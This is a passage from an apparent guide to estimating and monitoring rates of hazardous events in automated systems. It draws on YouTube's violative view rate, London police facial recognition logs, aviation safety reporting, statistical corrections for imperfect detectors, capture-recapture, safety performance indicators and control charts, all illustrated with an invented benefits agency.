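The random audit is the best basis for estimating a rate because only it gives every suspension a known chance of selection. The other sources yield more cases but in unknown proportions, and statistical methods can only partly correct for this. The log should therefore record who first noticed each entry into a hazardous state.

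Counts from a detector are easy to misread. Google reports that YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025. A higher total could mean that people uploaded more forbidden videos or that YouTube caught more of them. According to the NZ Herald, the company has also said that computers detect 94% of problematic videos before anyone views them. However, that percentage can include only videos that YouTube eventually found.

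Outsiders may classify an event differently from the organisation that runs the system. Big Brother Watch (2023), a British group that campaigns against facial recognition, sent observers to police operations in London. The observers saw people trigger an alert without being stopped, and the police sometimes recorded these matches as correct without further checks. Outsiders may also have better equipment, such as the school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, that filmed Waymo cars illegally passing the buses.

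### How airlines learn from flights that land safely

Commercial aviation has the most developed system for counting hazardous states, because accidents are too rare for airlines to learn much from them. In *flight-data monitoring*, an airline copies recordings of speed, height, engine power and other measurements from its aircraft. Software then searches every flight for measurements outside set limits. For example, many airlines require crews to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not at the right speed and on the right path by a certain height, often 1,000 feet. Most crews who break this rule still land safely, but the software counts each event, and the airline uses the number of flights as the measure of exposure.

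The recordings show what an aircraft did but rarely why. In US programmes, a "gatekeeper", often a member of the pilots' union, can contact the crew to ask what happened. Managers see the data without names. The regulator has agreed not to use the data to punish pilots, except for crimes or deliberate acts.

Pilots can also report *near misses*, events that could have caused an accident but did not. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn those at other airlines.

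The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Staff report to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names from the reports. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the penalty. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. Because reporting is voluntary, airlines cannot use the number of reports to measure how common a problem is. They need flight recordings for that, but they also need the reports to find problems the software was not programmed to detect.

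The benefits agency could copy both halves. Its payment system can serve as the flight recorder, and an ombudsman's office could receive clerks' reports, remove the names and publish the lessons. But an airline knows at once that a crew broke the rule, because the aircraft records its own speed, whereas the agency finds out later. Unlike pilots, clerks also don't share the danger they report.

### Views of videos that break YouTube's rules

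YouTube estimates its rate of hazardous events by random audit. Its *violative view rate* is the share of all views that go to videos breaking its rules. A view counts if somebody watches for any length of time, so a forbidden video that a million people watch counts for more than one that hardly anybody sees. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, explains how the company calculates it:

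1. A machine learning model gives each video a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the likelihood of a violation.
2. YouTube divides views into five groups, four by score and one for videos without a score, such as very recent uploads.
3. Each day it draws a random sample of views from every group, with extra views from groups that had more violations over the previous 90 days.
4. Trained reviewers judge the sampled videos.
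5. YouTube weights each group's result by its share of all views and adds them up.

In symbols, if group *k* receives a share *w* of all views and reviewers find violations in a share *v* of its sample, then

violative view rate = sum of *w* × *v* over the five groups.

The weighting prevents the oversampled risky videos from inflating the rate. Barnett tested the method on an imaginary day with 4,000 sampled views and a true rate of 0.2%. The estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. With simple random sampling, YouTube would have to review about 70% more views to match the grouped sample's precision.

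The rate was between 0.63% and 0.72% in late 2017, according to the NZ Herald. Barnett's latest figure is 0.18% for the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Google commissioned and paid for his assessment, which found the method statistically sound. He did not have access to the underlying data or evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions, and the margin covers only random sampling error. If reviewers wrongly flagged one acceptable video in 1,000, they would add about 0.1 percentage points to the rate, ten times the published margin.

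The rate also depends on YouTube's rules. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that the rate excludes spam and will rise if YouTube bans new types of content. Stricter rules on online gambling raised it slightly in 2025, so a fair comparison with 2021 would have to apply the same rules to both years.

A percentage of all views doesn't show how many violations occurred. The NZ Herald reports that YouTube declined to disclose the total number of views of forbidden videos, saying a percentage gave better context. At 0.18%, every billion views would include 1.8 million of forbidden videos. The percentage also doesn't show how harmful each view was, since a second of a mildly offensive clip counts as much as a whole video threatening a child. Nor does it show whether violations are concentrated. If they all occurred among the 1% of views in one language, 18% of the views in that language would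 break the rules, and the overall rate would still be 0.18%. The same limitations apply when companies publish the share of chatbot conversations that are risky.

### False alerts on London's streets

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition to look for wanted people in public places. Cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, currently of about 18,500 people, and alert officers to possible matches. The Met's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) is a public log that lists each deployment's place, duration, watchlist size, match threshold, number of alerts, outcomes and estimated number of faces scanned. From January to 16 October 2026, the Met scanned about 4.65 million faces in 295 deployments. The system produced 2,878 alerts, of which the Met confirmed 17 as false.

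The Met expresses false alerts as a share of the faces scanned, following the College of Policing's official guidance, *Key performance metrics* (2022), which says the rate should be 0.1% or less in most situations. The next table divides the same false alerts in three ways. It also includes a deployment at Oxford Circus that Big Brother Watch uses to criticise the official measure, and the period covered by the Met's 2025 annual report. The alert and deployment figures for that period come from Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*.

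| | False alerts | Per face scanned | Per alert | Per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% | 7 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| January to 16 October 2026 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% | 0.06 |

In 2026 there was one false alert for every 274,000 faces, every 169 alerts or every 17 deployments. A passer-by can use the first figure to judge how likely the system is to pick them out by mistake. An officer deciding whether to stop somebody needs the second, and a commander planning a week's operations might want the third.

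Oxford Circus would have met the College's standard although seven of its eight alerts were wrong. The standard is even easier to meet at the Met's current scale. A rate of 0.1% would have permitted 4,650 false alerts in 2026, more than the total number of alerts, true and false.

A trial by the British Transport Police shows that the false alert rate per face can be low even when every alert is wrong. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), the force scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. That is the same rate per face, 0.0003%, that the Met had reported. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, puts the final total at more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The rate per face had improved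 only because more people had walked past. One alert is too few to judge the software's accuracy, but so few alerts do suggest that few people on the watchlist passed the cameras or that the system missed them.

The Met's system has improved by every measure in the table. South West Londoner reports that false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, but the 2020 figure is based on the eight alerts at Oxford Circus.

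The log has weaknesses. It lists almost 50 alerts in 2026 as true but unconfirmed, and if all of them were wrong, the number of false alerts would nearly quadruple. Another 13 alerts have no classification. The row for Uxbridge on 1 October gives one false alert among 12,308 faces as 0.00008% instead of 0.008%, apparently because somebody entered a fraction as a percentage.

A false alert also need not lead to a stop. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. No false alert led to an arrest. If the hazardous state is "police stop an innocent person because of an alert", there were six entries that year instead of ten. The 2026 log gives outcomes only for each deployment as a whole,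 so entries cannot be counted this way. At Wood Green on 18 March, for example, officers took no action on 11 of 22 alerts. Two of the 22 were false, but the log does not show whether officers stopped the two misidentified people. Counting false alerts also misses correct matches to people whom the police should already have removed from the watchlist.

The overall rate also does not show differences between groups. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the proportion of people scanned who were black, which the public log does not record. If everyone faced the same risk, a result at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 18 times if half of those scanned were black,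 and about once in 13,000 if a fifth were. South West Londoner found that almost half of the 2025 deployments were in areas with a larger black population than the London average. Uneven exposure may therefore explain part of the imbalance without making the burden any fairer.

Laboratory tests have not settled whether live facial recognition is racially biased. They found significantly more false matches for black people at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, but not at 0.6 or above, and the Met now uses 0.64. Peter Fussey, a professor who reviewed the force's early trials, objects that its claims about bias are based on only seven false matches (Biometric Update, *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*).

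### What counting costs

The Met immediately deletes the facial data of passers-by who are not on the watchlist. This protects their privacy, but it means that nobody can later count the scanned faces by group or look for wanted people whom the system missed. The College of Policing's way to measure missed matches is to add police staff to a special watchlist, have them walk past the cameras and count how often the system recognises them. To estimate the share of each group among passers-by, the Met could send observers at random times, although judging ethnicity by eye is unreliable.

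The benefits agency has to keep more, because it must follow each suspension until it ends. It can replace names with codes, store the key in a separate office, and delete personal details once the appeal period has passed, while keeping the monthly totals. It should also bar clerks and the model from using the log to assess claims. Otherwise, a family whose benefits the agency had wrongly suspended twice might look suspicious because of those suspensions.

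Staff will report less if managers use the reports against them. Suppose one district reports 40 near misses in a month and another reports five. The first may be more dangerous, or its clerks may be more honest. If the agency ranks districts by these numbers, the first will soon report five as well, and the agency will have lost 35 warnings a month without preventing any mistakes. Kroll and colleagues list a culture of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster that are widespread in the technology industry. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s while operators and regulators discounted reports of earlier incidents. The agency should compare districts by random audit rather than by number of reports, and ask the clerks what has changed when reports suddenly fall.

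Some harm does not show up in any log. Someone who hears about the model from a neighbour may be put off applying. Another person may withdraw a suspended claim because she cannot face the paperwork, and a poorly designed log would record only that the case had ended. The agency should give withdrawals their own code and telephone a random sample of the families who withdrew to ask whether they were still entitled to the money.

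## Estimate the rate from incomplete counts

The invented benefits agency will never have a complete log, because every source of reports misses some entries. The agency can still estimate how often it enters each hazardous state, but every method depends on an assumption about what the counts leave out.

### When an audit finds little or nothing

Suppose the agency worries about sending money to the wrong bank account. Auditors telephone 3,000 randomly chosen claimants, and all of them have received their payments. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no entries in *n* cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives, approximately,

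highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ n.

For 3,000 cases this is 0.1%, so the agency could still be misdirecting payments on 1,000 of a million claims a year. Drug companies use this *rule of three* when no one in a trial has a particular side effect. It also works for subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 300 of the 3,000 claimants have irregular earnings, the agency can rule out only rates above 1% for them.

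The rule assumes that the auditors would have recognised an entry. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an automatic check on a chatbot that takes food orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so the 100 passes put no upper limit on how common other kinds of defect were.

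A small count also needs a suitable margin of error. The formula used earlier for the clerks' catch rate gives a margin of zero when auditors find no entries, and a range that extends below zero when they find one in 3,000. The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. For *k* entries in *n* cases, its 95% limits are

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k × (n − k) ÷ n + 0.96)) ÷ (n + 3.84).

If the auditors find four misdirected payments, the estimated rate is 0.13% and the interval runs from 0.05% to 0.34%, or about 520 to 3,420 claims a year. The interval assumes that entries occur independently. If one faulty update caused all four, the true uncertainty is larger.

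Auditors may also meet a kind of mistake that nobody has listed. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next case reveals a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases examined. If six kinds appear exactly once in 3,000 files, the chance is about 0.2%. A manager who checks this figure after every batch and stops testing as soon as it looks low will tend to stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often somebody checks it. The paper's basic method requires test cases that resemble those the system will meet in use.

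### Detectors that make mistakes

An agency that cannot pay people to read a million files can run a language model on all of them. Suppose the model looks for the hazardous state "the agency overlooks evidence that a claimant has sent", and raises an alarm on 1.2% of files. Some alarms are false, and the model misses some real entries. Its *specificity* is the share of files without an entry that it correctly passes, or one minus the false positive rate. The alarm rate is then

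alarm rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which its two authors published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the true rate is 0.002 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.25%. The 12,000 alarms therefore imply about 2,500 entries. The next table shows how this estimate changes if the assumed accuracy is slightly wrong.

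| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated entries in a million files |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 2,500 |
| 70% | 99% | 2,900 |
| 90% | 99% | 2,200 |
| 80% | 99.2% | 5,100 |
| 80% | 98.8% | 0 |
| 80% | 98.5% | −3,800 |

A ten-point error in sensitivity changes the estimate modestly, but a 0.2-point error in specificity doubles it or reduces it to zero. As in the forecast, false alarms have a larger effect than missed entries because almost all the files contain no entry. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong.

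Measuring specificity this precisely requires people to check many files. If they check 1,000 files without an entry and the detector passes 990, its specificity is 99%, give or take 0.6 points. Reducing that margin to 0.1 points would take about 38,000 files. If these came from a random sample, the agency could count the entries in them and know the true rate to within 0.05 points. The correction would give the rate only to within 0.13 points, so the agency would do better to ignore the detector.

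Small samples can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to one catalogue where the specificity estimate rested on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction also fails when a detector raises no alarms, as with the food-ordering chatbot, because the result is then zero or negative whatever the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. The interval can show that a corrected rate may mean little, but it does not make a weak detector more informative.

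*Prediction-powered inference* is a newer method that starts from a random sample labelled by people and uses the detector only to adjust it:

true rate = human rate in sample + λ × (alarm rate in all files − alarm rate in sample).

The weight λ should be higher when the detector's alarms agree more closely with the human labels. Suppose people read 4,000 files and find 12 entries, a rate of 0.30%. The detector flags 52 of those files, or 1.30%, compared with 1.20% of all files. The sample contains slightly more suspicious files than usual, so the estimate should fall, to 0.28% if λ is 0.17.

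False alarms raise both alarm rates equally, so on average they cancel out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight λ, even if the detector is biased. But the choice of λ affects how many human labels are needed. For this detector, the best λ is about 0.17, which saves around 13% of the labels, while setting λ to 1 would require about four times as many labels as using no detector. If the specificity were 99.9%, the best λ would save just over half of the labels.

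Researchers disagree about which method is more robust. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference can become biased if the labelled sample has a different mix of cases from the files being measured. But the correction needs the detector to be equally accurate on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested AI judges that marked two language models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Using the same accuracy figures for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. The agency can label a fresh random sample of its own files each quarter, so prediction-powered inference suits it better.

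### Sampling risky cases more heavily

At a true rate of 0.25%, a random sample of 4,000 files would contain only about ten entries. The agency could find more by auditing a larger share of the files it considers risky, as YouTube does with views, and then counting each entry in proportion to the number of files it represents:

estimated entries = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of selection) over all the entries found.

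| | Files | Audited | Entries found | Files each one represents | Estimated entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 50,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 25 | 1,500 |
| All others | 950,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 475 | 950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 62 | | 2,450 |

Without the weights, 62 entries in 4,000 files would suggest a rate of 1.55%, six times too high. If the agency audited only high-risk files, it would miss 950 entries. The total is sensitive to the two entries in the second row, because finding one more would add 475.

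Pinterest, the image-sharing service where Dobi works, samples items by their views and risk scores, but gives every item some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues report that using the scores raised the share of violations in samples of the same size by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, using them narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. When the researchers relied too heavily on the scores by raising them to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores.

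When a model guides the sampling, the sample can also leave out cases the model gets wrong. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. Each method used labels for 2.5% of the transactions and calculated a range that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time. The range contained the true rate 92% of the time with random sampling, but only 63% to 82% of the time with three model-guided methods. The model had given 39 of the fraudulent transactions a less than 1% probability of being fraud. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without these cases made the rate look lower and more certain than it was.

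All three methods chose partly at random. A random share is necessary because it gives auditors a chance of finding what the model misses, but it is not enough when entries are very rare. The agency should also calculate the rate from a purely random sample. If this rate differs widely from the weighted estimate, the agency should check the risk scores and collect more labels before publishing either figure.

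### Entries that nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The agency can compare two sources of reports in the same way, a method known as *capture-recapture*:

estimated total = (found by first source × found by second source) ÷ found by both.

Suppose audits find 200 wrongful suspensions, complaints reveal 150, and 30 appear in both. The audits found 30 of the 150 complaint cases, or 20%. If they also found 20% of all cases, the total is 1,000. The two sources together identified 320 different cases, so 680 remain unknown.

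*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of the method to deaths in Gaza. It lists four assumptions behind the basic method: the population does not change between the two counts, every case has the same chance of being found, records are matched correctly, and the sources are independent. The last assumption is doubtful at the agency because auditors can recognise a mistake only if the file contains the evidence, and a family with a welfare adviser is more likely both to supply evidence and to complain. The next table divides the same cases by whether the family had an adviser.

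| | Audits | Complaints | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an adviser | 90 | 90 | 27 | 300 |
| Without an adviser | 110 | 60 | 3 | 2,200 |
| Sum of the two groups | 200 | 150 | 30 | 2,500 |

The undivided counts gave 1,000, less than half as many. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that sources in public health often overlap too much in this way, which makes totals too low. Dividing the cases reduces the problem, but the sources may still depend on each other within each group. The figure of 2,200 is also based on only three shared cases, and with six it would be 1,100.

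More sophisticated models still need an assumption to estimate the total. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that models can fit the observed cases equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. They argue that analysts who cannot justify an assumption should not produce an estimate. The agency can report the 320 confirmed cases as a minimum, and should publish a larger figure only if it also states the assumption behind it.

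### Verdicts that arrive late or never

Verdicts come only after a review or an appeal, so recent months always look better than they were. The agency can correct for the delay using older cases:

estimated entries = entries confirmed so far ÷ share usually confirmed by this time.

If appeals normally confirm half of a month's known mistakes within three months, the agency can estimate an eventual total of 600 from 300 confirmations after three months. But if the appeals office falls behind, fewer confirmations will arrive in that time and the agency will appear to be improving, so it should check whether the delay has changed.

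Some decisions prevent anyone from seeing the outcome that would show whether they were correct. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) gives the example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants release. Similarly, if a claimant gives up after a suspension, the agency may never find out whether the claim was correct.

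Suppose the agency suspends 10,000 claims and obtains verdicts on 6,000, of which 2,400 were correct claims. It could report that 40% of its suspensions were wrong, but this assumes that the 4,000 unresolved cases resemble the others. Without that assumption, it can calculate only two limits:

lowest rate = confirmed mistakes ÷ all suspensions = 24%

highest rate = (confirmed mistakes + unresolved cases) ÷ all suspensions = 64%.

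More suspensions of the same kind would not narrow this range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains a range when decision-makers have information missing from the data, and a single figure only under further assumptions. The agency can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by investigating a random sample of the unresolved cases. If investigators resolve all 400 cases in a sample from the 4,000 and find 100 mistakes, they can estimate that there are 1,000 mistakes among the 4,000 and that the overall rate is about 34%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) suggests collecting further outcomes where they would reduce uncertainty the most for their cost.

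### How many families are affected at once

The forecast multiplied entries by the average time in the state to find how many families would be without their money at once. The same calculation, known as *Little's law*, works for counted entries. If clerks and supervisors together leave 7,056 wrongful suspensions a year, and each lasts six weeks, the number of families is

(7,056 ÷ 52) × 6 = 814.

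The law holds for long-run averages, so a faulty update could push the number far above 814 for a few weeks.

Suspensions that average six weeks can vary widely in length. If 90% last one week and 10% last 51 weeks, the average is still six weeks, but about 692 of the 814 families whose money is stopped at any moment are in the second group. If the agency surveyed only those 814 families, it would conclude that most suspensions last nearly a year. If it examined only suspensions that had already ended, it could miss the longest ones. It should therefore follow all the suspensions that began in a given month, including those still open, and report how many last beyond one week, one month and six months.

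### How much hazard a safeguard removes

A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches a model in use and raises an alert when it detects a likely error. Engineers often judge it by the share of errors it detects, but missing one error may be much more dangerous than missing another. Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures based on what happens to the whole system:

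safety gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

residual hazard = average of (safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor)

availability cost = average of (useful work without the monitor − useful work with it).

The first two add up to the hazard that the model would create without a monitor. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in 53 simulated drives with various camera faults. In each drive, a pedestrian stepped out in front of the car. An alert from the monitor made the car brake. They scored the same monitor in two ways.

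| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed about three-quarters of the hazard with little drawback when the test counted errors, but when it counted accidents, the monitor prevented only half of them and cut the car's driving time by 80%. Some of that reduction occurred because the test treated a car that had braked as stopped for the rest of the run. False alerts can also reduce safety. In a test of emergency drone landings, the monitor sometimes rejected a good landing site when no other was available.

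The benefits agency can apply the same measures to its clerks. If they catch 70% of the 29,400 wrong flags, the safety gain is 20,580 avoided suspensions, the residual hazard is 8,820 wrongful suspensions, and the downside is 1,600 improper claims whose flags they wrongly dismiss. But suppose each suspension they prevent would have lasted one week, and each one they miss lasts six. The clerks then prevent 20,580 weeks without money for families and leave 52,920, so they remove 28% of the hazard measured in weeks, rather than 70%.

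### Why each group needs its own estimate

In the forecast, 40% of the wrong flags fell on the tenth of claimants with irregular earnings. If the 7,056 wrongful suspensions follow the same pattern, about 2.8% of these claimants lose their money by mistake each year, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate of 0.7% matches neither group's rate, and it can fall even when the group at greater risk becomes worse off. For example, if wrongful suspensions rose to 3,200 among claimants with irregular earnings and fell to 3,150 among the rest, the total would drop by a tenth.

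The detector's error rates also need to be estimated separately for each group. Suppose the agency overlooks evidence in 0.25% of files in both groups, but the detector's specificity is only 97% for claimants with irregular earnings, whose files are more complicated. The detector would flag about 3.2% of their files. If the agency corrected that figure using the overall specificity of 99%, it would estimate that it overlooks evidence in 2.8% of their files, eleven times the true rate. A detector that missed more entries in one group could similarly hide a real difference between the groups.

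Small groups make separate estimates less certain. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that, in predictions about Alzheimer's disease, ranges designed to cover a set share of all patients covered too few in some groups, while ranges fitted to each group separately became unreliable when a group had few patients. The agency can audit more files from small groups and reweight them in the overall estimate. If it audits 30 files from a group and finds no entries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% for the rate, and the agency should publish that limit rather than a rate of zero.

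## Set thresholds and decide in advance who acts

The invented benefits agency estimates that it wrongly suspends about 7,056 claims a year, or 136 a week. If that rose to 150 a week, one manager might blame bad luck and another might want to switch off the model. They will find it easier to agree on what number should trigger action, and who should act, before wrongful suspensions reach that level.

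### A claim, a measure and a threshold

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires manufacturers to use *safety performance indicators*. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a post co-written by Aaron Kane, defines such an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A measurement without a threshold or a claim is an ordinary performance indicator. How smoothly a car takes corners, for example, matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes.

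The agency could build an indicator from its tests of clerks.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Clerks catch at least 65% of the model's wrong flags |
| Measure | The share they catch in a quarterly test with 320 seeded wrong flags |
| Threshold | 60%, or 192 of the 320 |
| What a lower result refutes | The claim, and any estimate of wrongful suspensions that relies on it |

The threshold is 60%, below the claimed rate of 65%, to allow for chance. If clerks do catch 65% of wrong flags, a test result will fall below 60% only about 3% of the time. At 65%, clerks miss 10,290 of the year's 29,400 wrong flags. Supervisors catch a fifth of those, which leaves 8,232 wrongful suspensions. If a test showed that clerks caught only 55%, the agency would have to raise that estimate to about 10,600. Somebody would still have to find out whether the clerks had too little time, the files had become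 harder or the training had failed.

A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a claim can be false even when its indicator looks fine. For example, the agency's seeded files might be easier than real ones. A safety case also contains too many claims for each to have an indicator. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for instance by checking for losses that none of them predicted. If a family lost its home after a wrongful suspension while every indicator looked normal, the agency would need to add or change an indicator.

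UL 4600 distinguishes *lagging* indicators, which count events such as crashes, from *leading* indicators, which warn of them. It does not allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone. The clerks' catch rate is a leading indicator, and the number of families who miss their rent is a lagging one.

Some thresholds apply only to a whole fleet. Suppose a company claims that its cars have at most one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. A fleet of that size would cover 100 million kilometres in about 31 weeks. One incident would therefore be weak evidence against the claim, but if the claim were true, the chance of two within four weeks would be less than 1%.

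### Confidence that rises slowly and falls quickly

A threshold gives only a yes or a no. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose using operating data to raise or lower confidence in a claim by degrees. They divide an opinion about the claim into three parts that add up to 1. With *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that count against it,

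belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

One example is a component that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in its performance. In use, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the component misses at least half of the nearby cones.

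Suppose five of the ten frames are violations. If engineers only added these results to the test data, belief would fall slightly, to 0.954. Herd and Heinemann add the results, then move some belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations. The disbelief from these ten frames alone is 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42, so belief would fall to roughly 0.56. It would then recover gradually as frames without violations accumulated.

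The method behaved this way in simulated drives, which shows that the formula does what its designers intended, but not that a belief of 0.56 corresponds to any particular risk of a crash. The simulator also had the position of every cone, whereas a real car has no count of the cones it fails to detect. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only on drops that persist, which would prevent overreaction but lose some of the speed the penalty was meant to provide. The method suits a car that produces new measurements every second better than it suits the agency, which tests its clerks four times a year.

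### Checking the assumptions behind the safeguards

Leveson proposes indicators that monitor the safeguards themselves. Every safeguard relies on assumptions about how people will use it and the environment it will operate in. For each assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, she asks the organisation to record the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if it is false.

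A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, killed 71 people in 2002. Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance device called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A controller told one crew to descend while TCAS told them to climb, and they followed the controller. The system's designers had assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that airlines would train pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller, and that pilots would do so. Leveson reports that the control centre had for a while been running night shifts with fewer than two controllers, that the airline's training had long fallen short of what the designers assumed, and that nobody had checked whether pilots would follow TCAS. Maintenance work had also disabled the controller's audible collision warning without his knowledge. Checking the night rosters or the training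 records could have revealed the danger before the flights.

Collecting more metrics doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. NASA was gathering 600 safety metrics a month before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the accident. After the accident, NASA created an independent authority to approve technical decisions. One of Leveson's indicators for this authority is how long approvals take, because engineers may start to bypass it if it delays their work. If approvals slow down, managers can find out why before anyone breaks a rule.

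The invented agency might start with three assumptions.

| Assumption | Check | When | Action if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks have half an hour for each flagged file | Compare the number of flags with the hours worked | Weekly | Keep paying claims that clerks have not reached |
| The payment system releases unconfirmed suspensions | Suspend a dummy claim and see whether the money goes out | Weekly, and after every software update | Release payments by hand |
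| Warning letters reach claimants | Telephone 100 claimants who did not reply | Quarterly | Stop treating silence as a sign of guilt |

The evidence for this approach is encouraging but limited. Leveson cites a drinking-water plant where researchers used a related method to identify 43 warning signs. The staff already used six of them, and the plant adopted 14 of the 43 for its safety management system. Experienced people evidently found the signs useful, but we can't tell from this whether using them prevented any accidents. Leveson calls for more careful evaluation.

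### How people get used to danger

In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool. When somebody turned the unit off, probably to save money, staff raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. This stopped the alarm from going off constantly, but it also removed the early warning of a dangerous rise. An audit two years earlier had found many of the plant's other faults, but the company had not made sure that anyone fixed them.

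Leveson believes that most major accidents follow this kind of *drift*, in which people gradually relax safeguards under cost or time pressure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the *normalisation of deviance*, in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Rubber seals were damaged on earlier flights, but the shuttles returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Kroll and colleagues see similar conditions in the technology industry, including constant rush and weak internal controls. Their evidence is a set of cases, so it cannot show how common drift is or how often it ends in an accident.

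At the agency, drift might begin when a clerk skips the payroll record on a busy afternoon and no family complains. After a few months, no clerk opens the record, although the agency's forecast is still based on clerks doing so. A manager might also respond to frequent alarms by raising a threshold. Whoever set a threshold should therefore have to approve any change to it and publish the reason.

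### A weekly chart

Factories have long used *control charts*, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s, to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. If wrongful suspensions occur independently, the standard deviation of the weekly count is about the square root of its average. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average:

136 + 3 × √136 = 171.

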